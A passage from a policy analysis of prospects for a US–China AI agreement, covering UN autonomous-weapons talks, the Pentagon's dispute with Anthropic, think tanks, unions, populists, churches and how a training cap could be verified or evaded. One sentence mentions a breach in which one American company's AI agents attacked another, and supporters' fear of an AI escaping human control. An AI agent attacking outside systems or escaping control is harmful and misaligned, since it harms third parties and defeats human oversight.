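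By September 2026, governments had done part of that work. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records a preparatory meeting that month, where the American delegate praised the agreed description and the passages on human control but wanted several more years of talks on questions such as when armies must review a modified weapon. Those questions matter a good deal for software that changes every month. But the United States has now obtained much of the common understanding it asked for in 2023 and has moved no closer to accepting a treaty, which suggests that the lack of a definition was never its main objection.

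Singapore's delegate made a better case for patience at the same meeting, arguing that a binding agreement may be the gold standard, but a premature one that the most capable military powers refused to join would hardly be effective. Brazil, Mexico and others replied that more discussion would only repeat the past ten years. Most speakers on both sides wanted to keep the talks in this forum because the major military powers belong to it.

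When the full conference opened in Geneva on November 16, its chair proposed two years to negotiate a binding protocol. The United States proposed five years of talks toward a non-binding agreement, and Britain, France and Germany wanted to leave the question open, according to The Straits Times. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in support of a binding agreement (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). Its director put the number of opponents at about a dozen, including the United States, Russia and Israel.

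The dozen prevailed because the convention works by consensus. Governments agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without deciding that it would be binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief called this a significant achievement. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, complained that governments had agreed to keep talking for a fourteenth year.

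The most visible American groups at the talks all wanted binding rules. The Future of Life Institute sent its head of military AI governance, Anna Hehir, and Human Rights Watch, based in New York, pressed governments to act. These groups can cite polls in which most people oppose such weapons. Contractors did not need to send anyone because the American delegation was already arguing for the outcome most of them would prefer, which in Olson's terms gave them the benefit of a lobby without paying for one.

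Campaigners could still get a treaty on autonomous weapons if a majority of governments negotiated one outside the current talks, as governments did for landmines in 1997. But the United States could stay out, and the treaty might then stigmatize the weapons without binding the countries that make most of them. A president would have to change the American position before the United States could join, and contractors would need 34 senators to block ratification only after that happened.

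### The Pentagon against Anthropic

Frontier AI developers also sell to the Pentagon, but they disagree about how freely it should be able to use their models. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic had barred the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow all lawful uses, and the company refused.

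At the end of February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant mainly for suppliers that a foreign adversary might use for sabotage. The label threatened Anthropic's business with other defense contractors as well as with the Pentagon. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work. It accepted all lawful uses but said its contract still ruled out domestic mass surveillance and the direction of autonomous weapons.

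Courts have disagreed about the label. In August a federal court in California found that one version of the label was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by lawyers at Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

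Anthropic left open the future use of fully autonomous weapons. Amodei wrote in February that they might prove critical to national defense, but that current models were not reliable enough to control them, and he offered to help improve the models' reliability. Pentagon officials objected mostly to letting a supplier veto a lawful military operation, which is understandable even to someone who shares Amodei's doubts about the models.

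The administration has since turned this objection into policy. Tanner and colleagues describe a presidential memorandum of June 5 that orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum also gives the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons. The 2023 version requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and a senior review of certain weapons, but does not ban autonomous weapons.

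An AI company that lobbied for a treaty on autonomous weapons would now risk losing government work. A developer could instead ask for a slowdown in frontier training and say nothing about weapons, or even offer the armed forces an exemption to win votes. But a broad exemption would be dangerous, because each government would have to trust that the other was not using its military laboratories to train the models its companies had given up.

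The appeals court's reasoning would also complicate a verified slowdown. If an American company's influence over a model used by the military is a security risk, defense officials will surely call foreign inspectors' access a greater one. Negotiators could try to limit inspectors to counting chips and measuring computation, which would reveal less than access to the models.

### What the think tanks argue

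Most think tanks let their scholars disagree, so a publication usually reflects only its authors' views. The conservative Heritage Foundation is an exception because it expects its staff to take the same public positions.

Heritage made an early case for American primacy in *The U.S. Should Oppose the U.N.'s Attempt to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015), in which Steven Groves argued that such weapons could make American forces more effective and that existing law was sufficient. The government's position eleven years later is very close to his. Groves wrote long before today's frontier models, so the paper is little evidence of how Heritage would treat limits on training.

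Bryan Clark and Dan Patt of the Hudson Institute, another conservative think tank, made a related argument about military strategy in *Hedging Bets* (2024). They argued that the United States can no longer expect to dominate every kind of war and should build specialized forces, made up largely of uncrewed systems, for the hardest cases, such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. They were not writing about treaties, but anyone who accepts their plan has a reason to oppose a treaty that restricts uncrewed systems.

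The America First Policy Institute, which veterans of Trump's first administration founded in 2021, supports American primacy but does not oppose every deal. Trump said in May 2026 that he and Xi had discussed working together on AI "guardrails", including for biological, nuclear and cyber threats. In *President Trump’s AI Leadership is winning support*, Salvador (2026) called it "absolutely correct" to bring China to the table and suggested that Trump might earn a Nobel Peace Prize.

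Salvador wanted workable agreements by September on keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and on acceptable uses. He said that technical verification could replace blind trust in China, and warned against undue burdens on American companies. Xi's visit led to the planned hotline for AI incidents, which is far more modest than what Salvador wanted. Still, an institute this close to the president has publicly accepted the idea of a verified deal with Beijing. That could make such a deal easier to support for Republican senators who would never vote for anything that looked like a UN regulator.

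Researchers at several institutes support both deterrence and limited understandings of this sort. Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) concluded in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) that a ban on all military AI was unlikely to work, but that governments might agree to restrict particular uses. They recommended starting with small steps. Scharre is a former Army Ranger who led the working group that drafted the Pentagon's original directive on autonomous weapons, so opponents would find it hard to dismiss him as naive about war.

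At RAND, which does much of its work for the government, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr examined Hendrycks's plan for deterrence by sabotage in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). They warned that threats to attack rivals' AI projects could themselves be destabilizing. Other RAND researchers have studied how countries could verify an AI agreement, which suggests they think one is possible. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), published shortly before the September summit, is doubtful about a slowdown but does not rule one out.

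The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) has published work that is compatible with a standards body of friendly governments. In *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson recommended ways to strengthen the international network of government AI safety institutes. Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, has also argued for tougher enforcement of chip controls on China. The two positions do not conflict, because China was not in the network.

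Support for negotiation is strongest at Brookings and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, though neither has become a center of advocacy for a halt. In *A Roadmap for a US-China AI Dialogue* (Brookings, 2024), Graham Webster and Ryan Hass proposed a focused official dialogue that would cover military uses of AI. In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (Carnegie, 2024), Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick argued that no single world body would govern AI and that several overlapping institutions were more realistic. On that view, a weapons protocol and a standards body could proceed separately, and either could continue if the other failed.

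Weapons makers pay for some of this research. In *Big Ideas and Big Money* (2025), Ben Freeman and Nick Cleveland-Stout of the Quincy Institute, which favors military restraint, added up disclosed donations. Over about five years, the hundred largest defense companies gave leading American think tanks more than $34 million. The Atlantic Council received about $10 million, CNAS nearly $7 million and CSIS about $4 million.

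Some think tanks also receive money linked to the AI industry. Brookings discloses support from large technology companies, including Google and Microsoft. Politico reported in 2023 that RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy. The foundation's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic and has long funded work on AI risk.

Contractor donations do not predict think tanks' positions very well. CNAS takes more money from contractors than almost any other think tank, yet it published one of the more careful arguments for AI arms control. Funding may have more influence over which questions researchers study, since contractors have little reason to pay for research on how to ban their own products.

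### Why officers carry weight with undecided senators

Senators voting on a weapons agreement cannot judge for themselves whether a drone swarm would hold off an invasion, and some of the relevant evidence is secret. Most therefore rely on someone else's judgment. Retired officers and weapons experts are an obvious choice, and their endorsement also protects senators from accusations of being weak on defense. Supporters of earlier arms treaties recruited generals for this reason.

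The political scientist Randall Calvert gave a further reason in a 1985 article, "The Value of Biased Information", arguing that advice is most informative when it goes against the adviser's usual leanings. Suppose a senator thinks an agreement is equally likely to be good or bad for American security. A disarmament group endorses every good agreement and 95 percent of bad ones, so its support raises the senator's confidence that the agreement is good from 50 percent to only about 51 percent. A skeptical general endorses 80 percent of good agreements and 20 percent of bad ones, so the general's support raises it to 80 percent.

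A general's opposition to an agreement is less credible if the general works for a company that would lose sales under it. Former defense officials often work for contractors. The Government Accountability Office found in 2021 that 14 large contractors employed about 1,700 recently departed senior and acquisition officials from the Defense Department in 2019. Retired officers now have ties to AI developers too. Paul Nakasone, the general who ran the National Security Agency until 2024, joined OpenAI's board that year.

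Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, has a record that would impress an undecided senator. He led Project Maven, the Pentagon program behind today's Maven system, when Google employees protested against it in 2018. In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, his former employer, he called the company's limits reasonable and said that no current language model should control a fully autonomous lethal weapon.

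## Labor unions, populists and religious groups

Retired generals can reassure senators about a treaty but persuade few voters. Unions, churches and populist broadcasters reach millions of people, and many of these groups now distrust the AI companies. They mostly took up AI because they worried about jobs, children or human dignity, and most of what they ask for would apply only within the United States.

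### What unions want

The AFL-CIO, the largest American labor federation, has 65 member unions representing nearly 15 million workers. At its June 2026 convention, it committed itself to eight principles on AI, listed in its *Resolution 7* (2026). They include stronger bargaining rights, limits on harmful uses of AI at work, copyright protection and a voice for workers in AI research. The federation also wants a better safety net for people who lose their jobs. Congress, state legislatures and employers could grant all of this without an international agreement.

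AFL-CIO's *Resolution 9* (2026) contains the federation's broadest international commitment on AI, a promise to seek "global standards" for its use based on the same principles, with the stated purpose of keeping work centered on people. Neither resolution proposes an AI treaty or limits on training. But the federation does not oppose international agreements in general, since it supports continued American engagement with the Paris Agreement on climate change. It also plans to press workers' priorities at the G20, which would be a natural place to ask for labor terms because Britain will seek its Manchester Compact there next year.

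The American Federation of Teachers (AFT), which has nearly 2 million members, opposed the "unrestricted use of AI in warfare", a possible subject of a treaty, in its July 2026 resolution *Preparing for the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. The union did not ask for a treaty there, and its main demands concern classrooms, bargaining and a "tech tax" on AI profits and data centers. It also accepts funding from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic for its academy that trains teachers to use AI.

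Other unions have fought over particular jobs. SAG-AFTRA, which represents actors, struck for 118 days in 2023, partly to require consent and payment when studios make digital copies of performers. The Communications Workers of America backs a bill that would let customer service callers ask for a human agent based in the United States. The Teamsters want a human operator in every heavy self-driving truck, but in 2023 and 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed California bills that would have required one.

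An agreement on frontier models would do little about these disputes, because existing AI can already imitate a voice or answer a phone. Even MIRI's draft would let companies keep selling the models they have. A slowdown might help workers indirectly by giving them more time to adapt before the next model arrives. But many unions blame an earlier international agreement, the North American Free Trade Agreement, for the loss of factory jobs. Shapero, in *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers*, quotes Shawn Fain, president of the United Auto Workers, comparing the promises made for AI to those made for that agreement.

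At the same event, AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler called a race to advance AI without protections "reckless and dangerous". In the AFL-CIO's announcement of its AI program, she also rejected the idea that the United States must choose between competitiveness and workers' rights. These statements leave her room to support a slowdown that China joins, but she has given no sign that she would accept one in which the United States fell behind.

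The closest link between organized labor and the campaign for a halt is *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which the AFL-CIO's technology institute, the AFT and SAG-AFTRA endorsed. The declaration includes a clause for the same ban on superintelligence as the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement. Neither document mentions a treaty.

### Why construction unions want data centers

The AI boom threatens some union members' jobs and creates work for others. North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU), an alliance of construction unions with more than 3 million members in the United States and Canada, has partnerships with OpenAI and Microsoft to build facilities and train workers. Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026) puts data centers at 2.3 percent of American construction spending. That share is small, but many other kinds of construction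 are growing more slowly, and construction workers without a project live on unemployment benefits until those run out.

Technology companies get political help in return. Union members speak for data centers at council meetings and lobby local officials where the projects are unpopular. *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers* (Levy, 2026) describes the two sides working together against local opposition. Union opposition also helped block bills to regulate data centers in Illinois and Pennsylvania, according to E&E News' *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules*.

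The AFL-CIO has tried to satisfy both camps. In a June resolution, it demanded that companies build and run data centers in the United States with union labor and pay their fair share of energy and water costs. Only about 11 percent of American construction workers belonged to a union in 2025, so requiring union labor would be a large gain for the building trades. Sara Nelson, president of the Association of Flight Attendants, told Bloomberg Law that the resolution did not adequately address unions' concerns about AI.

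### The data center moratorium

Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, made this division harder to manage in March 2026, when they announced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act. The bill would immediately stop construction of new AI data centers and expansion of existing ones. Before lifting the moratorium, Congress would have to pass laws to make AI safe, share its economic gains with workers, keep electricity prices from rising, and protect the environment.

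The moratorium on AI data centers would stay in force until a new law "expressly terminates" it, so a weak law would not end it by accident, according to the bill text quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on June 24 with nine cosponsors, all Democrats. Data centers would also have to report their workers' wages and benefits and their water and energy use, according to the Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

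Unions responded according to what their members stood to gain or lose:

| Union | Position on the moratorium | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| National Nurses United | Endorsed it | Untested AI in hospitals; health effects of data centers |
| American Association of University Professors (AAUP) | Endorsed it | Democratic control of technology |
| Association of Flight Attendants | President wants a slowdown; no formal endorsement as of June | Surveillance and lost jobs |
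| AFT | Declined to endorse it | Wants safeguards; defers to the AFL-CIO |
| International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers | Told members to lobby against it | Construction jobs |

The AAUP and the AFT disagreed even though the AAUP belongs to the AFT. The AAUP rejects the idea that workers must choose between good union jobs and oversight of technology. But a moratorium forces that choice, at least for a while, on an electrician whose next job is at a data center.

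The moratorium would also be a blunt way to slow AI. Progress would slow because companies could no longer add data centers, but it would not stop, because they could keep training models in the ones they already have. If algorithms improve threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues estimate, then after two years those data centers could train a model that would take nine times as much computing power today.

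The bill also bans exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable safeguards, because companies could otherwise move their projects abroad when construction stops at home. The ban would cover China, according to Noor's *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*. The required safeguards include protection for workers, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Some friendly countries might fail that test, such as the United Arab Emirates, where OpenAI is helping to build a huge data center and trade unions are not allowed.

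This clause is the part of the bill most relevant to an international agreement because American negotiators could offer chips to countries that adopt safeguards. But Congress alone would set the terms, and the sponsors mention no inspectors in their summaries to check whether foreign governments enforce their laws.

Noor considers the bill highly unlikely to pass the Senate. The fight over it is still useful evidence of how construction unions might treat an agreement, because they objected to losing building work, and agreements differ greatly in how much of that work they would eliminate. A standards body would eliminate almost none. A cap on training would reduce demand for the largest clusters, but companies would still need data centers to run existing models for customers. Construction unions would probably object most to MIRI's limits, which would leave investors little reason to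 keep building at the present rate.

### The populist right

Steve Bannon objects to the AI companies mainly over who governs the country. In Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion* (2026), he asks whether "the tech bros" or the American people will be in charge. He also thinks people who build a mind are playing God. Rachel Bovard of the Conservative Partnership Institute, which trains conservative staff and activists, shares much of this view. She says libertarians ran the conservative coalition for decades without sharing her values, and she does not want the investor Peter Thiel to lead it now.

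But Bovard welcomes AI as a tool and wants the United States to stay ahead of foreign adversaries. A conservative could agree with her about Silicon Valley and still reject a slowdown in AI development that depended on China keeping its promises.

Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck both endorsed the Pro-Human declaration. Bannon also signed an open letter from the group Humans First, alongside the Tea Party activist Amy Kremer and dozens of pastors and local organizers. The signatories asked Trump for an executive order requiring safety tests before companies release frontier models, according to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*. They compared this to the government's controls on nuclear material and its certification of aircraft. They are seeking a domestic rule, and so far Trump has made testing only voluntary.

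Their records suggest they would be much less friendly to an international regulator. As Trump's chief strategist in 2017, Bannon pushed for withdrawal from the Paris Agreement. Beck's 2012 novel *Agenda 21*, written with Harriet Parke, depicts a totalitarian America created by a United Nations program. Neither case concerned AI, and either man might make an exception if he fears superintelligence enough. Still, an agreement that let foreign officials enter American data centers would resemble what Beck has warned his audience about for years.

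A deal that Trump himself negotiated with Xi would be easier for the populist right to support. Steinhauser, who also signed the Humans First letter, has already called for one. Straight Arrow's *Populists on the left and right see AI as a threat* describes Bannon as betting that Republicans can take on the AI companies through the president. But a binding deal would also need Congress, so the populist right would eventually have to support a law that gave federal officials more power. Many of its members dislike federal power almost as much as they dislike the United Nations.

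### Churches and international rules

Pope Leo XIV, the first pope from the United States, addressed AI in his 2026 encyclical (a formal letter on church teaching), *Magnifica Humanitas*. He wrote that AI can bring on conflict more quickly and make it more impersonal, a passage included in *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare*, a guide from the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops. Human Rights Watch's *Vatican urges strict regulation of artificial intelligence in war* (2026) quotes him asking for "the most rigorous ethical constraints" on military AI and for clear responsibility at every stage, from design to use.

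Those passages set a moral standard that a treaty could serve, but they contain no call for one. In *The machines must not choose who dies*, Owuamanam (2026), a Jesuit in training and humanitarian worker, argues that states should take the pope's call to "disarm" AI literally. He wants a binding agreement that bans autonomous weapons designed to target people and strictly limits others.

The previous pope, Francis, was more explicit. He urged nations to adopt a binding international treaty on AI in a message released in December 2023, according to CryptoSlate's *Pope Francis advocates for 'binding international treaty' on AI regulation*. His appeal covered AI in general, so a Catholic senator could cite it to support limits on frontier models as well as weapons. Vatican diplomats have also supported binding rules in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons.

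American evangelicals have said more about human control of AI than about international law. In 2019 the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention published a statement of principles that accepts AI in warfare but requires human oversight of lethal action. The statement would be consistent with both a treaty requiring human judgment over force and the Pentagon's position that existing law is enough. In May 2025 the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez wrote to President Trump supporting useful AI tools but opposing autonomous machines that are smarter than people and that nobody knows how to control.

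Moore's organization, the Congress of Christian Leaders, endorsed the Pro-Human declaration. Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals, signed it as an individual, so his signature does not commit the association's dozens of denominations. None of these texts commits evangelical leaders to supporting an agreement with China or prevents them from doing so.

### What these groups could add, and at what price

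Olson's theory helps explain why these groups could matter. A union or church has already organized its members for other reasons and has staff, meetings and members in nearly every state, so it needs few extra resources to campaign on AI. Olson called this sort of lobbying a "by-product". Unions may also have some credibility on AI. Ryan (2026), in *New Data Shows High Trust In Unions On AI, AFL-CIO Says*, reports that workers trust unions more than either political party to push for protective AI policies, though the data come from the AFL-CIO itself.

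Together, unions, populists and religious groups can reach both parties. Most unions are close to the Democrats, while Bannon, Beck and many evangelical leaders have a Republican audience. The Teamsters talk to both parties. Their president, Sean O'Brien, spoke at the Republican convention in 2024, and the union endorsed no presidential candidate that year. The AFL-CIO passed a resolution in June honoring Pope Leo and promising more partnerships with religious groups, according to North Shore AFL-CIO's *A Summary of Resolutions Passed at the 30th AFL-CIO Convention*.

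None of these groups can guarantee votes. About 150 members of Congress are Catholic, and many of them ignore their bishops on abortion or immigration. A union divided over data centers may decide it is safest to say nothing about a treaty.

Unions would probably ask for something in return for active support, as they did with the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement, which replaced NAFTA in 2020. Unions played a large part in writing its labor terms, according to People's World's *AFL-CIO labor panel delves into future of unions*. One term lets the United States seek action against an individual Mexican factory that denies workers their right to organize. The AFL-CIO endorsed the agreement, and the Senate approved it by 89 votes to 10. Fain and many auto workers still call it a sellout.

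Labor provisions for an AI agreement would most naturally go in the implementing legislation. Construction unions might ask for little. NABTU (2026) supported a Senate bill on data centers in January because it protected the workers who build them. Other unions could ask for advance notice of layoffs caused by AI, money for retraining, or a right to bargain before an employer introduces a new system.

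Some of these terms could lose as many votes as they gained. Suppose an implementing bill has 57 supporters in the Senate. A bargaining clause that won over five Democrats but drove away three Republicans would leave the bill with 59 votes, one short of the 60 usually needed to end debate. Retraining money would probably be a safer concession, since it would not give unions new power over employers.

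Religious groups might want human control over lethal force, and the populist right might want protections for children and a guarantee that no foreign body could give orders to Americans. That guarantee would be easier to write into a two-country agreement than into one with a world regulator. A demand about lethal force could provoke much more opposition, because adding it to an agreement on frontier training would give weapons makers a reason to oppose an agreement that many of them could otherwise ignore.

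## Would China join and comply?

More groups make their position depend on China than on anything else. Anthropic says it would slow down if other leading developers, some of which are Chinese, verifiably did the same. ITIF opposes a ban partly because it expects China to continue developing AI. Alex Karp of Palantir would favor a pause if the United States had no adversaries. The AFL-CIO has given no sign that it would accept a pause that left the United States behind.

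China might refuse to join an agreement, or it might join and cheat. A refusal would be public, and the United States would not have to limit itself. Cheating could go undetected for years while the United States obeyed the limits. Opponents of participation often treat these as one problem, but inspectors can only help with cheating.

### Three answers

Some Americans expect that China would cheat and any limit would bind only the United States. The arms control opponents who cite the secret Soviet germ weapons program make this argument. In a 2024 Foreign Affairs essay, Matt Pottinger, a former White House official, and Mike Gallagher, who had led the House committee on China and joined Palantir later that year, argued that Washington should try to win its rivalry with Beijing instead of managing it. The essay was not about an AI agreement, but a senator who shared their view would expect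 little from one.

Opponents of an agreement can point to Xi Jinping's September 2015 promise to Barack Obama that China would not hack companies to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. Such hacking seemed to decline for a while, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. This is good evidence against relying on China's word, but weaker evidence against an agreement with inspections, because the 2015 promise did not include any.

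Supporters of a halt, including MIRI and Bernie Sanders, think China has its own reasons to want one, since an AI system that escaped human control would threaten the Communist Party as much as anyone else. Brendan Steinhauser, the Republican strategist who called for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi, is counting on the same shared interest. But because China is in second place, it would gain from a slowdown whether or not it fears the technology, so it has a reason to sign an agreement and then catch up in secret.

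The Institute for Progress (IFP) and RAND's verification researchers take a third view, that nobody can know what China would do until someone has built ways to verify compliance and offered terms. Amodei proposed something similar to the UN Security Council on September 23. According to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), he wanted governments to start with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and after that a global alert system.

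This third view fits the evidence best, since Washington has never presented Beijing with a draft limit. Its weakness is that preparation takes time, and the longer it takes, the more chips inspectors would have to find.

### What the two governments did in 2026

Trump said after his May summit with Xi in Beijing that the two had discussed AI guardrails. China had other reasons to be agreeable. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) concluded that Beijing wanted to extend the trade truce and head off new tariffs and export controls.

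In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The State Department responded by drafting a letter to the countries that had signed the American statement in June. In the draft, the department wrote that they could not belong to both the US-led coalition and "duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations, according to a Reuters report quoted in *US AI take-sides push risks tech split, seen as futile gamble* (Qi and Yin, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The draft did not name China, but an American official told Reuters that the message was "you can't have it both ways". Reuters could not determine when or in what form the department would send the letter.

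Kazakhstan has joined both groups because it needs technology from both powers and wants a say in the rules, according to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*. The draft letter would not prevent a deal between Washington and Beijing. But a limit on training would also have to cover other countries where Chinese or American companies could rent data centers. Forcing those countries to choose between the two groups would make it harder to bring them into a single system later.

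Shortly before Xi's state visit in September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, in what China's commerce ministry called the countries' first dialogue on AI. Bessent proposed that each side notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. During the visit, the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on "risks and benefits" and to open a communication channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the subject "super intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI.

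Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither government has explained which incidents would qualify or what each would have to tell the other. The Hugging Face breach, in which one American company's agents attacked another, might not have counted. A hotline also works only if someone answers, and in February 2023 China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

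The hotline doesn't require either country to give up anything it values, so it is weak evidence of whether either would accept a limit. Using it could still build a record of how each country behaves. If China promptly reported an embarrassing accident at one of its own laboratories, that would be better evidence of good faith than public statements.

Trump played the agreement down within hours. "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot," he told reporters on September 26, according to Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). Three days later he said that governing AI jointly with Xi would hurt American companies. KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson had just warned on television that heavy regulation would mean losing "the race to China". Both men were objecting to giving up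 a lead, not arguing that China would cheat, so they could also object to an agreement that China fully complied with.

Trump has also said that leaving AI as it is "is China's position also". Chinese officials say otherwise in public. Foreign Minister Wang Yi called on October 23 for China and the United States to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). A ministry spokesman had said in September that China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). An agreement made through the United Nations would lose votes among American conservatives.

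The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi asked for closer coordination against AI's security risks. According to the Chinese account, Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Trump named super intelligence, farm products and energy as areas for more cooperation. That account mentions no progress on the hotline. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned at the same talks that regulation could hamper innovation.

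Xi may be truly concerned about AI, but his words are equally consistent with wanting to look responsible while the leading country slows down. No Chinese official offered in these statements to limit training or admit foreign inspectors. China's most specific request concerns chips. Roytburg lists looser American chip controls among Xi's main aims for the September visit, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that Washington has since imposed new curbs. The United States could test whether China would accept inspections by offering to relax some of these curbs, though Amodei opposes relaxing them.

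### Distillation and smuggling

On September 8, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Next Web reported this in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In talks in July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026).

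The Chinese reply is partly right. Distillation is common and is not itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. A company's breach of a supplier's terms of service does not prove that its government would break a treaty. Still, companies willing to break those terms on a large scale would probably look for loopholes in an agreement too.

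The accusation also weakens a common argument against slowing down. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. If so, Chinese developers depend heavily on American progress, and a slowdown in the United States would slow them too. But two people familiar with the Chinese companies told Reuters that distillation was only one of several factors.

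Chip smuggling is more troubling for an agreement. Jensen Huang of Nvidia told a Senate hearing on December 3 that he now believes smugglers are moving computers containing its chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He said Nvidia had complied with export controls, and a Justice Department official told senators there was no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company, according to Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

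China never agreed to American export controls, so chip smuggling does not violate any promise it made. But because of smuggling, nobody has a reliable list of the AI chips in China, and most plans for checking a limit on training begin with such a list. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

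### What verification would have to show

No inspection system catches every violation, and the Senate has not always demanded one that does. In 1988, when senators were considering a missile treaty with the Soviet Union, the negotiator Paul Nitze offered a more practical standard: the United States should be able to detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side its benefit.

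Suppose the United States and China agree that no training run may exceed 10^25 operations. Each country declares all its AI chips, and inspectors compare the declarations with manufacturers' records and then visit data centers to count. China declares a million chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100, but some others are missing from the records. If China gathered the missing chips in one hidden cluster and ran them at half their rated speed, a secret training run would take this long:

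| Chips missing from the records | Run of 10^25 operations | Run of 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1 year | More than 100 years |
| 10,000 | 23 days | 6 years |
| 50,000 | 5 days | 15 months |
| 140,000 | 40 hours | 5 or 6 months |

If a model slightly above the cap were already dangerous, the records would have to be accurate to within about 600 chips in a million, which seems unachievable. If the danger began at a hundred times the cap, inspectors could miss 50,000 chips and still have more than a year to notice. A low cap is therefore much easier to police, which favors limits as strict as those in MIRI's draft agreement, but developers are least likely to accept a low cap. At the rate of algorithmic progress that MIRI's researchers estimate, better algorithms would also use up a hundredfold margin in a little over four years.

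China would struggle to conceal a large cluster completely. Fifty thousand H100s, with their servers and cooling, would draw roughly 70 megawatts, about as much as 50,000 American homes. Intelligence agencies might notice the power lines or the heat, including from satellite images. China could avoid this by spreading the chips over many small sites, though they would then work together somewhat more slowly. It could also use Huawei chips, which do not appear in Nvidia's records, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories too.

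China might also train a forbidden model in a data center it had declared. Counting chips would not reveal this, because the same chips can train a model or run one for customers. Inspectors could monitor the data traffic between chips, since large training runs usually require much more of it than running a model does. But developers now do part of their training by having a model attempt problems many times and rewarding the good attempts, and generating those attempts looks much like serving customers. A developer could also split one long run into several shorter ones, each below the cap, unless the agreement counted all the computation that had gone into a model.

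Several groups of engineers are working on ways to verify compliance. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the hardware firm Amodo, describes tools meant to confirm claims such as "this compute is only being used for inference" (running finished models). Amodo is building a pilot system based on recomputation. In general, this method has the operator of a data center log its work, and inspectors rerun random samples on machines they trust. If 1 percent of the logged work were false and inspectors reran 1,000 samples, their chance of missing the deception would be below one in 20,000. But sampling cannot detect work that the operator left out of the log, so inspectors would also need to monitor power use and network traffic or check that the chips' memory had no room for a hidden model.

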